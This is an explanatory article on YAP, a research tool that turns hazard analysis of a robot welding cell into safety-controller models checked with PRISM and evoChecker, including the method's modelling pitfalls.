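# YAP: Mario Gleirscher's tool for deriving robot safety controllers from hazard analysis

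## What YAP does and the robot work cell it was tried on

YAP is a research tool for designing safety controllers, which are programs that watch a machine and its surroundings and intervene when a critical event occurs. Mario Gleirscher, a computer scientist who has worked at the Technical University of Munich, the University of York and the University of Bremen, introduced it in 2017. An engineer writes down the hazards of a machine and the possible responses to each. YAP translates these into a mathematical model, and a separate program, PRISM, searches the model for a controller that keeps risk acceptably low. The main published example is a factory cell in which a robot arm and a spot welder process parts that a human operator supplies by hand.

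Before a dangerous machine goes into service, engineers work out what could go wrong and record the results, usually as a table in prose. One row might require the welder to switch off when the operator comes close to the welding spot. To turn that row into code, a programmer has to decide what counts as close, which sensor measures it, which response comes first if the operator also has an arm on the workbench, and when the robot may start again. Gleirscher (2020) presents YAP as a way to carry the results of a hazard analysis into a controller model that engineers can verify. He mainly has autonomous and adaptive machines in mind, because their safety mechanisms are complex and highly automated.

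The controller has to get the machine going again after a hazard as well as make it safe. Cutting the power whenever anyone came near would be easy to program but would disrupt the work. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, list frequent conservative shutdowns and simplistic emergency stops among the things that still limit how closely people and robots can work together. The University of Sheffield's *Planning* page on the research project behind the work cell describes what the controller does when an operator enters the cell without permission. The controller detects the intrusion through the tracking sensors, switches the robot and the other machines into a suitable safety mode, and warns the operator. Once the danger has passed, it switches the cell back so that the interrupted task can continue.

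In *Verification of deciding requirements*, a guide for verification engineers hosted by the University of York, Gleirscher and Calinescu recommend using YAP to get from the hazard log to the controller design. The engineer needs a technical description of the workplace, a hazard log and a list of safety requirements, and can use any hazard analysis method that produces them. The approach assumes that the sensors reliably capture the information the controller needs, that the robot obeys a stop signal within milliseconds, and that the trained operator behaves within reasonable limits. They also warn that it requires experience in probabilistic model checking, which few safety engineers can be expected to have.

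### The ideas behind the tool

A safety controller can be simple, like the mechanism that reopens a lift door when someone steps into the gap. The robot cell is harder because its controller has to tell more situations apart. The list of those situations comes from the hazard analysis.

Engineers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to identify what can go wrong with a system and estimate how likely and how bad it would be. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021) breaks the estimate into the likelihood of the hazard, the likelihood that someone or something is exposed to it, the likelihood of a bad outcome once it occurs, and the severity of that outcome. Engineers have several established methods for finding hazards. In a fault tree analysis, for instance, they start from one unwanted event and trace it back to the combinations of basic failures that could cause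 it.

YAP produces a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states and actions in which some steps are open choices and some have random outcomes. In the work cell, for example, the controller might respond to an intrusion with a slow-down or a full stop, and the range finder has some probability of failing to detect the intruder. Formally, an MDP is a tuple (S, s₀, A, δ, L), where S is the set of states, s₀ the initial state and A the set of actions. The function δ gives, for a state and an action, a probability distribution over the states that may follow, and L labels each state with the facts that hold in it, such as "the welder is active".

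A policy specifies which action to take in each state of an MDP. "Cycle unless the sky is dark" is a policy for the commuter. Gleirscher and his colleagues consider only deterministic policies without memory, so the same state always leads to the same action. Once a policy fixes every choice, the outcome depends only on chance, and a program can compute the probability of an accident. The safety controller is the part of the policy that covers the controller's own actions.

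Model checking automatically examines everything a model can do to establish whether a stated property holds. Someone who plays through every possible game of noughts and crosses and finds that a careful player never has to lose has done model checking by hand. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can also calculate how likely an outcome is and search for the policy that maximises a chosen quantity. Because the examination is exhaustive, it works only while the model stays reasonably small, so an engineer who uses YAP has to leave out most of the physical detail of the machine.

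### The welding cell

The cell is at a UK manufacturing company that the papers do not name, and the University of Sheffield built a replica of it in a laboratory. In each cycle, the operator places a work piece on a workbench at the edge of a safeguarded area. The robot arm moves to the bench, grips the piece and carries it to the spot welder, where the robot and welder perform the weld together. The arm then returns the piece to the bench, and the operator removes it and puts down the next one. The bench has a left and a right receptacle for this exchange.

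An earlier safety analysis had led to two sensors. One is a range finder that sweeps a laser beam across the floor near the welder and measures the distance to the nearest person or object. It triggers a slow-down or an emergency stop as an intruder gets closer. Gleirscher and Calinescu reduce its signal to coarse steps in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020). An object inside the outer range means someone is in the cell, and an object inside the inner range means someone is at the welding spot. The other sensor is a light barrier across the workbench, which triggers a stop if something like an arm reaches over the bench while the robot or the welder is active. The laboratory replica used a Kinect camera for tracking instead. Covid-19 restrictions kept the researchers away from the physical equipment during a critical phase of the project, so they deployed and tested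 their controllers in a digital twin, a simulation of the cell.

For the robot's possible restrictions the researchers turned to ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It recommends four safety modes:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot keeps its power, but robot and operator are never active in the shared workspace at the same time.
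- In hand-guided operation, the motors only compensate for gravity, and the operator moves the arm by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot continuously adapts its speed to its distance from the operator.
- In power and force limiting, the robot works with reduced power and force, so that an impact stays below a set limit. The limits differ from one part of the body to another.

ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025, after the YAP papers appeared. The names and definitions above come from the 2016 specification, which the papers rely on.

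With these modes, the hazard table can list concrete responses. Gleirscher and his colleagues call the table a partial safety analysis of the cell. Each code abbreviates an event, so HRW stands for the human and the robot at the workbench.

| Code | Critical event | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRW | Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Cause | Robot performs a suitable mitigation, such as a safety-rated monitored stop; normal operation resumes after the operator has left the bench |
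| HW | Operator enters the workbench while the robot is away from it | Cause | If the robot brings a work piece to the bench, it switches to power and force limiting; normal operation resumes after the operator has left |
| HS | Operator has entered the safeguarded area while the robot or the welder is active | Cause | Welder switches off, robot switches to speed and separation monitoring, operator receives a notice to leave; both machines resume after the operator has left |
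| HC | Operator is close to the welding spot while the robot is working and the welder is active | Cause | Welder switches off, robot goes into a safety-rated monitored stop; both resume through a reset procedure after the operator has left |
| RC | Robot arm harshly collides with the operator | Accident | Robot avoids harsh active collisions |
| RT | Robot arm touches the operator | Accident | Robot avoids active contact |
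| WS | Welding sparks injure the operator (skin burns) | Accident | Welding process reduces injuries from sparks |

The controller acts in the four rows marked as causes. Gleirscher and Calinescu call such a cause latent when there is still enough time, or enough of the other resources the response needs, to prevent the accident. In HW, for example, an operator leaning over the bench while the robot is at the welder is in no immediate danger, but the situation becomes HRW as soon as the robot returns with a finished piece. If the robot has limited its force by then, a contact will do less harm.

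The researchers loosened one entry in the 2021 version of the table. In 2020 the robot had to respond to HRW with a safety-rated monitored stop, but the 2021 entry requires "an appropriate mitigation" and gives the monitored stop as an example. The change suits the method because it leaves more than one response to choose from. The researchers treat the requirements as candidates and generalise them into a design space, which is the set of all candidate controllers that the model allows.

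The table covers only measures that software can trigger. A fence around the robot or a soft covering on its arm also reduces risk, but neither needs a controller, and YAP is not used to design them.

### Origins, name and other uses

YAP grew out of work on automated vehicles. In *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) asked how such a vehicle could reach and keep a safe state in every situation, as a rational human driver tries to do. He modelled each possible source of danger as a small state machine that moves between phases such as inactive, active and mitigated, an idea that became the risk factor of the later papers. A risk structure combines the state machines that matter in a given driving situation. In one example, ten sources of danger, among them a sensor fault, an inattentive driver and low fuel, combined into 7,128 states with 51,984 transitions.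 When Gleirscher kept only the direct ways into a hazardous state, 112 states and 372 transitions remained. He wrote YAP to automate some of these analyses, and a preliminary version went online with the paper.

Vehicles remained the example for a while. In *Risk Structures*, a talk in Toulouse, Gleirscher (2019) used YAP to define six risk factors for a self-driving car, from a fault in its perception system to a collision, and described the whole approach as work in progress.

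The move to factory robots came with CSI:Cobot, a project of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York. Gleirscher and Radu Calinescu, both then at York, made up the project's planning team. In the 2020 paper on the welding cell, they extended YAP to translate risk structures into MDPs. Later that year, Gleirscher presented the hands-on guide to the tool at the second Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (FMAS). Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) published the fullest account of the work cell, the paper with the digital twin, in *Science of Computer Programming*.

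The theory caught up with the tool in 2021, when Gleirscher, Calinescu and Jim Woodcock worked risk structures out as an algebra and proved its basic laws. One of these laws concerns the risk space R(F), the set of all combinations of phases that a set F of risk factors can be in. For two sets of factors,

R(F₁ ∪ F₂) = R(F₁) ⊗ R(F₂),

where ⊗ joins every pair of states that agree on the factors the two sets share. An engineer can therefore build the risk spaces for two groups of hazards separately, join them afterwards, and get the same result as by treating all the hazards at once.

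Gleirscher wrote in 2017 that YAP stands for "yet another planner", and the user's manual still had that phrase in its title when he and Calinescu cited it in 2020. In the FMAS paper, YAP stands for "YAP Against Perils", and the manual's title, as cited there, has changed to match.

Besides supporting controller design, YAP can compute the risk space of a set of factors. With the algebra's three phases (inactive, active and mitigated), this space has at most 3ⁿ states for n factors, and fewer once the engineer rules out impossible combinations. YAP can also work out mitigation orders, which rank these states by how much danger remains. In the basic order, one state is at least as good as another if every factor is in an equally good or better phase. For example, a state of the welding cell with HS active and HC mitigated is better than one with both active. The basic order cannot rank that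 state against one with HS mitigated and HC active, because each is better in one factor, so the engineer needs estimates of severity to compare them.

YAP also generates minimal cut sequences. A minimal cut set is a set of events that together cause an unwanted event, none of which can be left out, and a minimal cut sequence adds the order in which they must happen. For example, a gas leak can lead to an explosion if a spark follows it, but not if the spark dies out before the leak begins. Lastly, the tool offers a light symbolic simulation, in which the engineer steps through how critical events occur and are handled, without any physics.

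Gleirscher offered the program, its manual and the welding example for download from his website or on request. The 2020 experiments used version 0.5.1, and the manual had reached version 0.7 by June 2021. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, October 2021) refers to version 0.8 and later, which also generates executable controller code and a reference model for testing it. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the tool in 2026.

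## Describing the process, the hazards and the responses

The workflow in Gleirscher's FMAS paper has twelve steps. In the first eight, the engineer describes the work cell in a PRISM file, and its hazards and the possible responses in YAP files. YAP later merges these files into one model. The running example here is HRW, the hazard in which the operator's arm and the robot are at the shared workbench at the same time.

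### The process model and its activities

In step 1 the engineer models the cell as it would run without a safety controller. Each actor (the robot arm, the welder, the operator) becomes a module with a few variables. Each thing an actor can do becomes a guarded command, a line of code with a name, a condition and an effect. In plain words, the command for the robot's move to the workbench is:

```
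[robot moves to workbench]
     the work cycle is still running
 and the safety mode is normal, speed and separation
     monitoring, or power and force limiting
 and the robot's current activity is exchanging a work piece
 and the robot is somewhere other than the workbench
 and it has a piece to put down or one to pick up
  →  robot location := workbench
```

The controller influences the robot's actions through the line about safety modes. The list leaves out the safety-rated monitored stop, so the robot cannot start this move once the controller has switched the cell to that mode. The list differs between actions; for example, Gleirscher and Calinescu let the robot grip a work piece in hand-guided operation but not travel to the bench. The engineer has to put the right list on every command, because a movement without one would continue in the model during a stop.

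The model is coarse, with only four possible locations for a person or robot arm: at the table, at the shared workbench, in the cell or at the welding spot. It therefore uses the same state for a gripper ten centimetres from the operator's hand and one at the far end of the bench. The engineer has to define when a work cycle ends, because PRISM adds up scores along each run of the model, and a run that could repeat a scoring loop forever would have no finite total. In the example, the cycle ends when the piece is finished, the bench and gripper are empty and maintenance is done.

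In the 2020 model, several actors can have a command available in the same state, so the operator may act again before the controller has responded, even though a real controller is much faster than a person. Gleirscher and colleagues changed this in 2021 by making the actors take turns, with the controller getting a turn after every physical action.

In step 2 the engineer divides the process into activities and writes one YAP file for each. The file for exchanging a work piece has four entries. One makes the activity inherit the hazards of a more general activity, "moving", and the other three name the activities that can follow: welding, idle and off. YAP can draw a graph of all the activities reachable from "off", which helps the engineer find a missing or wrong transition before building on the model. In the hazard analysis, the engineer then lists hazards separately for each activity.

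### Risk factors and their dependencies

In step 3, the engineer turns the hazard list into risk factors. The list might come from a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks how each part of a process could deviate from what its designers intended. The example has five risk factors for welding, including HRW.

A factor has four phases, and five kinds of event move it between them. An endangerment takes HRW from inactive to active, a mitigation takes it to mitigated, and a resumption returns it to inactive. If the accident happens, HRW enters its mishap phase. An alleviation, such as shutting down the cell and calling the emergency services, can then limit the harm, but the FMAS paper omits alleviations from its example.

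The engineer next states how the factors depend on one another. HRW has three such entries:

- `requires (HW)` means that HRW can become active only if HW, the factor for the operator's arm on the bench, was active before.
- `prevents (HC)` means that while HRW is active, HC cannot become active. An operator at the bench is not also close to the welding spot.
- `mitPreventsMit (HS, HC)` means that the mitigation of HRW blocks the mitigation of HS and HC, presumably so that two responses do not interfere with each other.

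Gleirscher had given these dependencies an exact meaning in 2019. Let σ be the phases of all factors before a step and σ′ the phases after it. The first entry then stands for the set of steps

{(σ, σ′) : if σ′(HRW) = active, then σ(HW) = active},

and the risk model keeps only the steps in this set. With several dependencies, a step has to belong to all of their sets. Adding a dependency can therefore remove behaviour from the model but never add any, and the order in which the engineer writes them makes no difference.

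Gleirscher and Calinescu also give accidents dependencies. RT, in which the robot touches the operator, requires at least one of HRW, HS and HC, while RC, the harsh collision, requires exactly two of them. Both dependencies are hypotheses about how accidents happen, and the engineer has to justify them from the hazard analysis.

Dependencies shrink the risk space. Leaving mishaps aside, HC, HRW and HS have 27 combinations of phases. In the 2021 version of the example, HC and HRW prevent each other, which removes the 12 combinations where each is either active or mitigated and leaves 15. The justification is that only one operator works in the cell. The model has no state for one person at the bench and another by the welder, which can happen if a colleague walks in.

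A wrong dependency can also affect the finished controller, because YAP builds the dependencies into the conditions for detecting a hazard. In the 2021 model, a "close" signal from the range finder counts as HC only if HS has already occurred and HRW is not active. The wording of a hazard matters for the same reason. The FMAS paper describes HW as the operator's arm on the workbench, and with that meaning `requires (HW)` causes no problem. In the hazard table, however, HW covers only an operator who reaches in while the robot is away, so the same entry would exclude an operator who reaches in when the robot is already there.

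For each factor, the engineer also writes two versions of the condition that defines when the hazard is present. The true condition for HRW is that work is under way in normal mode and the robot and the operator are both at the bench. The detection condition replaces the operator's presence at the bench with "something has interrupted the light barrier". The engineer adds the detection condition only in step 7, with the responses, but the random events of step 6 depend on the difference between the two conditions. They always agree if the sensor is perfect, but if the barrier fails to register an arm, HRW is present and the controller does not respond.

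### Scores for actions and comparisons for modes

In step 4 the engineer gives individual actions a risk score for each hazard. The score counts only when the action takes place while that hazard is present. The FMAS paper prints the scores for HC:

| Action | Risk score while HC is present |
|---|---|
| Robot moves to the workbench | 5 |
| Robot and welder carry out a welding step | 10 |
| Robot and welder finish and leave the welding position | 5 |
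| Operator approaches the welding spot | 7 |
| Operator leaves the cell after a warning | 0 |

YAP converts the scores into a form that PRISM can add up over a work cycle. The same action can have different scores for different hazards. In the 2021 model, the robot's move to the bench scores 5 for HC and 9 for HS, while its move to the welder scores 9 for HC and 5 for HS. All the scores must be on one scale, so the engineer must be able to defend the claim that a welding step is twice as risky as a move to the bench.

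In step 5, Gleirscher asks the engineer only to compare pairs of activities and pairs of safety modes, not to give them such absolute scores, because engineers often do not know the risk level of a mode in a given situation. For example, how dangerous speed and separation monitoring is depends on where the operator stands and what the robot is doing, but it is easier to judge that the mode is safer than unrestricted operation. The engineer records the results in two risk gradient matrices, one for activities and one for safety modes. Gleirscher and Calinescu suggest comparing two activities by how much movement, force and speed they involve, and two modes by how much they let the machines do.

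A positive number means that a switch lowers risk. The example has six modes: the four from the ISO specification, normal operation and a full protective stop. The engineer enters only half of the matrix and YAP fills in the other half with the signs reversed, on the assumption that switching back undoes exactly what the first switch gained. The complete matrix for the safety modes is:

| From / to | Normal | Hand-guided | Speed and separation | Force limiting | Monitored stop | Stopped |
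|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Hand-guided | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Speed and separation | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Force limiting | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Monitored stop | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Stopped | −4 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

YAP uses the matrix to decide whether a mitigation may change the mode. If c is the current mode, t the mode that the mitigation aims for and g(c, t) the entry in the matrix, then

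new mode = t if g(c, t) ≥ 0, and c otherwise.

The response to HRW is a switch to a monitored stop. From normal operation the entry is +3, so the cell switches. The operator might instead reach over the bench and trigger HW, whose response is force limiting, while the cell is already in a full stop because of another hazard. The entry from "stopped" to "force limiting" is −2, so the cell stays stopped. Without the rule, the response to a lesser hazard could release the robot during a more serious one. The rule also allows a switch when the entry is zero, meaning the two modes are equally safe, as with hand-guided operation and force limiting.

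The matrix for activities works the same way. A change from welding to exchanging a workpiece scores +2, a change from welding to idle +4, and switching off after welding +5.

In this example, the comparisons are equivalent to a ranking. If normal operation has the value 0, speed and separation monitoring 1, hand-guided operation and force limiting both 2, the monitored stop 3 and the full stop 4, then every entry in the table is the difference between two of these values. Using the same ranking for every hazard is a simplification, because limiting the robot's force makes a collision less harmful but does nothing about welding sparks.

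### Human error, sensor failure and mishaps

Up to this point nothing in the model happens by chance. In step 6 the engineer adds probabilities to the PRISM file, starting with the operator. The FMAS paper splits the operator's entry into the cell into a decision and a physical action. When the operator is idle outside the cell and a piece is on the bench, the decision command sets a flag with a probability that depends on whether entry is permitted:

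- If entry is permitted, the operator decides to go in with probability 0.9.
- If entry is forbidden, the operator decides to go in with probability 0.2.

The flag allows the physical action but does not force it. The model represents a mistake and deliberate misuse in the same way, which may be too simple for other machines.

The model includes the range finder's error in the operator's physical action. When the operator enters, the sensor's reading changes to "near" with probability 0.95 and stays the same with probability 0.05. If the operator acts on every decision to enter, an undetected person ends up in the cell on 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one in a hundred, of the occasions when the operator should stay out. The model could include machine faults in the same way, such as a robot sometimes failing to grip a piece, but the example contains none.

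The engineer must also give each accident a probability. For HC, the action that can lead to the accident is the operator leaving the cell, the probability is 5% and the severity is 5. The 5% applies if the hazard is present and the controller has missed it or not yet dealt with it. For HRW, the action is the operator placing a work piece on the left of the bench, and the probability is 1%.

The conditions behind these numbers are easy to get wrong. In the FMAS paper, the true condition and the detection condition for HRW both require the cell to be in normal mode. The modelled chance of an HRW accident therefore drops to zero as soon as the controller switches to any other safety mode, even force limiting, in which the robot keeps moving. Similarly, if the cell is already in speed and separation monitoring because of HS, an arm on the bench next to the robot does not count as HRW.

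The model also overstates severity. PRISM scores actions rather than their outcomes, so the model adds the full 5 points every time the operator leaves the cell with HC present, whether or not anyone is hurt. The expected severity is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Gleirscher could have corrected this by adding an intermediate state, but each correction would have doubled the size of the model.

The engineer supplies all the probabilities by hand. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a mishap from accident statistics, observations or experiments, and the chance of human error from an analysis of the operator's tasks. They had no such data for the welding cell. Gleirscher and Calinescu call their values best guesses, and the values differ between the papers. The chance of a mishap from HC is 20% in their paper and 5% in the FMAS paper, while the chance of forbidden entry is 10% in their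 paper and 20% in the FMAS paper.

### Mitigation and resumption

In step 7 the engineer designs the response to each hazard. It can combine a change of safety mode, a change of activity and a safety function. For HRW, the YAP file contains three entries:

| Entry | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Work is under way in normal mode, the robot is at the bench and something has interrupted the light barrier | HRW becomes active |
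| Mitigation | HRW is active | Tells the operator to leave the workbench and switches the cell to a safety-rated monitored stop |
| Resumption | The operator is no longer at the workbench | Turns the notice off and returns the cell to normal mode |

Normal mode is only the preferred target of the resumption. The gradient rule is reversed here, so a resumption may keep or raise the risk level, but the controller must also account for the other hazards. In one command that YAP generated for the FMAS paper, HRW is over while HS is still active, and the cell goes to speed and separation monitoring instead of normal mode. The 2021 version states the more general principle that the controller picks the most permissive combination of mode and activity that is acceptable given every hazard still active or mitigated.

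That version also sets the order of steps in a response. The controller changes the safety mode, then the activity, then turns on the warning. The factor counts as mitigated only once its cause has gone. To resume, the controller turns off the warning, then changes back the safety mode, then the activity.

Detection of HRW relies on the light barrier, but its resumption checks the operator's location in the model. The modelled controller can therefore miss the operator's arrival at the bench, but it always correctly determines whether the operator has left. Gleirscher and Calinescu assume that the cell's tracking system supplies the location. An engineer who doubts that would have to write the resumption using a sensor reading and give that sensor an error rate.

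These entries show why Gleirscher says the engineer needs substantial knowledge of the process model. They refer to variables in the PRISM file, such as the robot's location and the state of the light barrier. YAP does not read that file to find out what the actors do, so the engineer has to declare separately that the robot arm can be exchanging work pieces, welding or switched off, and that the welder can be welding, idle or switched off. Without this declaration, YAP assumes that an actor can take part in any activity.

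In step 8 the engineer adds alternatives, which create the choice that PRISM later resolves. HRW has only one mitigation in the FMAS paper, and HS has three. Each comes with estimates of how much it disrupts production, how much it bothers the operator and how much effort it takes:

| Response to HS | Disruption | Nuisance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation monitoring | 9 | 9 | 8 |
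| Safety-rated monitored stop | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Protective emergency stop | 2 | 6 | 3 |

If higher values mean more disruption, the emergency stop disrupts production least, which can hardly be the intention. Gleirscher and Calinescu mention that restrictions in PRISM led them to maximise costs and to treat a higher nuisance as better. If higher values are also better here, the table makes sense, since a robot that only slows down disrupts the work less than one that stops. Other entries do not fit that reading. In their paper, an emergency stop in response to HC has a disruption of 10, and in the FMAS paper, a monitored stop has a nuisance of 9 in response to HS but 1 in response to HRW.

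For HS, speed and separation monitoring is at least as good as both alternatives on all three measures if higher values are better, but the emergency stop is best on all three if lower values are better.

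## Generating candidate controllers and selecting one

Before YAP can assemble the model, the engineer has to score the cell's ordinary work as well as its risks, because otherwise a controller that stopped the cell for good would look ideal. In step 9, the engineer can give each action of the robot, the welder and the operator a value for productivity, processing time or energy use. In the 2021 model, for example, the robot's moves to the bench and to the welder both have the constant `h` as their productivity score, and gripping a work piece has `m`. As with the risk scores, YAP turns each column of values into a reward structure, PRISM's name for such a set of scores.

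### From hazard files to guarded commands

In step 10, YAP inserts its part of the model into the PRISM file from step 1. The engineer marks where it goes beforehand with placeholders, written as comments so that PRISM ignores them.

| Placeholder | What YAP inserts |
|---|---|
| TYPES | Global type declarations |
| PREDICATES | Global definitions, such as the true condition and the detection condition for each hazard |
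| CONTROLLER | The module for the safety controller |
| REWARDS | The reward structures |
| MODULEHOOK | Extra variables and commands for a particular actor, such as the robot arm |

YAP then writes three files:

- `model.prism` contains the complete MDP, including every candidate controller.
- `model.props` lists properties to check on the whole design space.
- `model_pol.props` lists properties to check on a policy once PRISM has found one.

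The controller module consists of guarded commands, just like the modules for the robot and the operator. From the mitigation entry for HRW, YAP generates this one, here in plain words:

```
[switch the safety mode because of HRW]
     the work cycle is still running
 and the safety mode is normal
 and HRW is active
  →  safety mode := safety-rated monitored stop
```

YAP has already applied the risk gradient matrix at this point, so the command contains only the resulting mode. Resumption needs more conditions, because the right mode to return to depends on all the other hazards:

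```
[resume the safety mode after HRW]
     the safety mode is normal
 and HRW is mitigated
 and HS is active
 and HC, HW, WS and RC are inactive
 and RT is mitigated or partly resumed
 and the operator is not at the workbench
 and the notice to leave the workbench is off
  →  safety mode := speed and separation monitoring
     HRW := partly resumed
```

In the "partly resumed" phase, the controller has reset the safety mode but not yet the activity. YAP generates a separate resumption command for each combination of risk state and current mode, which would be tedious and error-prone to do by hand.

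The design space exists because several commands can apply in the same state. For HC, Gleirscher shows three mitigation commands that all apply when the cell is in normal mode and HC is active. One switches to a monitored stop and two switch to a full stop, with different alarms. The model doesn't specify which command the controller uses, so PRISM has to select one.

PRISM writes the policy it selects as a Markov chain, a model with no open choices left. The output is a list of numbered states and a list of transitions between them. In state 510 of the example, HRW is active and the notice to leave the workbench is off. State 511 shows the notice switched on. One line connects them:

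`510 511 1 si_HRWmitfun`

The line gives the old state, the new state, the probability and the name of the action. It means that in state 510 the controller warns the operator, with probability 1.

### What the engineer asks PRISM

Steps 11 and 12 consist of questions to PRISM in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system can develop. E means "in at least one run", A "in every run", F "at some point" and G "at all times". The engineer begins by checking that the model is well formed:

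| Question | Formula | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can hazard f occur before the work cycle ends? | E F (f ∧ ¬final) | Yes |
| Can the cell finish a cycle? | E F final | Yes |
| Can the cell get stuck before the end? | E F (deadlock ∧ ¬final) | No |
| Is hazard f unavoidable? | A F f | No |
| Is some initial state also a final state? | ∃s: init ∧ final | No |

Hazards need to occur in the model, because any controller perfectly handles a hazard that never occurs, which makes the result worthless.

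Next comes the choice of a policy. To get the most productive one that keeps accumulated risk at or below a limit s, the engineer writes

R{productivity} max=? [C] ∧ R{risk} ≤ s [C],

where R is an expected total and C tells PRISM to accumulate the scores along the run. If the engineer asks PRISM to optimise two quantities at once, there is usually no single winner. PRISM then returns a Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one quantity without getting worse on the other. Gleirscher and Calinescu show a front with five policies. They compared three queries in their experiments:

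- The "maximum use" query maximises how much the controller reduces risk, together with the probability of finishing the work piece and the maintenance of the cell. It approximates an operator who causes as much trouble as possible.
- The "maximum productivity" query maximises productivity and the same probability of finishing. It gives no credit for avoiding accidents.
- The "optimal use" query looks for the best controller in terms of effort and nuisance.

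When PRISM listed several policies for a query, they examined only the first, to limit the manual work.

The safety question needs some care, because no controller can stop an operator from walking into the cell. Gleirscher therefore replaces "the hazard never occurs" with two weaker requirements: the controller responds to every hazard it detects, and the probability of an accident stays below a limit. For the accident probability, the query is

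P=? [¬accident W safe].

W stands for "weak until". The formula holds for a run that has no accident before it reaches a safe state, and also for a run that never reaches a safe state but has no accident. A robot that froze forever beside the operator would therefore count as accident-free. PRISM calculates the probability from each hazardous state and reports the lowest, average and highest values. The average gives every state the same weight, however rarely the cell enters it. For the whole design space, PRISM calculates the minimum over all policies, so the figure describes the worst policy.

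The requirement to respond closes the gap left by "weak until". Gleirscher and colleagues state it as

A G (f active → P≥p [F f mitigated]),

with a matching formula for the return to inactive. In the 2020 paper, the formulas for detecting and handling a hazard begin with A F instead of A G. As printed, they are already true in the initial state, where no hazard is present, so even a controller that never responded would pass. The 2021 versions require the response at all times.

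PRISM could not optimise several quantities and enforce every requirement in one query, so the researchers split the work. PRISM first checks the design space and selects a policy. The engineer then loads that policy back into PRISM as a Markov chain and checks the remaining properties. Because the search ignores those properties, the selected policy may fail the later check, and the engineer then has to try another policy from the Pareto front or change the model.

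### Competition between the controller and the operator

The 2020 version had a more serious fault, because its actors did not take turns. The policy decided who acted next, so PRISM chose the steps of the operator, the robot and the welder as well as the controller's, based on what improved the score. If productivity was rewarded, the policy could let the robot finish something before the controller intervened.

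For example, in a policy from Gleirscher and Calinescu's paper, the operator approaches the active welder. The range finder detects this, but the robot and the welder still carry out another work step before the controller switches the cell to a protective stop.

The researchers worked around the problem by adding a reward for reducing risk, which made PRISM select the controller's actions more readily. Even with this reward, a policy that includes the operator's decisions is safe only if the operator makes those decisions, and a real operator has never seen the policy.

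### The 2021 redesign

Gleirscher and colleagues removed the competition in their 2021 model by using turn-taking. A variable records whose turn it is. The turn does not change when the operator decides to enter the cell, but it passes to the controller when the operator actually enters. The controller can then respond, up to and including the warning, before the welder's next step.

They also turned each choice between responses into a decision parameter. For example, the command for a monitored stop in response to HC now has the extra condition that the parameter for HC selects the monitored stop. They made any choices left to the operator and the machines random. The result is a parametric Markov chain, in which every choice is either random or determined by a parameter whose value is still to be set.

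To fill in the blanks, the researchers used evoChecker, a tool that runs an evolutionary search. It tries out combinations of parameters, evaluates each with a probabilistic model checker, and builds new combinations from the better ones. In the welding cell it looked for controllers that satisfy one constraint and do well on three objectives over a limited period:

- The probability of getting stuck before the end of the cycle is zero.
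- Productivity, divided by the sum of disruption and effort, is as high as possible.
- Nuisance to the operator is as low as possible.
- The sum of the risks from all hazards, each multiplied by a scaling factor, is as low as possible.

The output is again a Pareto front, now three-dimensional, from which the engineer picks a controller. Because evoChecker accepts constraints and objectives together, the two-stage verification is no longer necessary. It can also minimise quantities such as disruption directly, so a higher estimate in the 2021 example means more disruption. The two emergency stops for HC have disruptions of 9 and 10, and the monitored stop has 7.5. Alarm intensity is also a parameter. The nuisance of an emergency stop is 5 times the alarm intensity with a visual alarm and 9 times with an additional sound, so the search can reduce nuisance by making the alarm weaker.

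The redesign also makes the controller less flexible. A decision parameter has one value throughout, so the controller always responds to HC in the same way, whereas a policy for the MDP could choose a different response in each state. Some of that flexibility was unrealistic, though, because an MDP policy can depend on anything in the model, including the operator's true location when the sensors have missed it. *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) addresses this by using PRISM on partially observable models, in which a controller can base its decisions only on what it observes.

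When the model treats the operator's choices as random, the policy covers everything the modelled operator might do, which is better than assuming convenient decisions. But the result is then an average over the operator's assumed habits, and it doesn't give an upper limit on the risk from an operator who always makes the worst choice.

### Resuming work with several hazards open

Suppose the operator has left the welding spot, but the controller has not finished dealing with HS and HRW. The resumption entry for HC names normal mode as its target, and returning to it at once would ignore the other two hazards. In such a case the controller picks the most permissive acceptable combination of activity a and safety mode m, which Gleirscher and colleagues write as:

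(a, m) = arg max { ∇r : ∇r < (aₜ, mₜ) }, over all factors f that are active or mitigated.

Here (aₜ, mₜ) is the target of the resumption and ∇r is the change in risk according to the gradient matrices. The notation is loose because it compares a change in risk with a pair of modes.

In the command the researchers print for this situation, the cell goes to power and force limiting. The outcome fits a simple reading of the rule. For each open hazard, take the mildest response on its list, and then use the strictest of these. The mildest response to HS in the 2021 model is speed and separation monitoring, and the mildest to HRW is force limiting, which is the stricter of the two. The same reading explains the resumption command for HRW above, where only HS was still active. (The 2021 risk graph in fact excludes HC and HRW being mitigated together, so the printed command illustrates the rule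 but should never run.)

### Traps in the model

Several mistakes can produce a controller that looks optimal and is not. Most of them come from the way PRISM handles scores.

| Trap | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer enters costs on the normal scale, but the query maximises them | PRISM prefers the most disruptive or annoying response | Invert the scale for every cost, or use evoChecker to minimise |
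| PRISM counts a score whatever the outcome of the action | The severity total rises even in runs without an accident, so a limit on severity can exclude good controllers | Add an intermediate state for the outcome, at the price of a much larger model |
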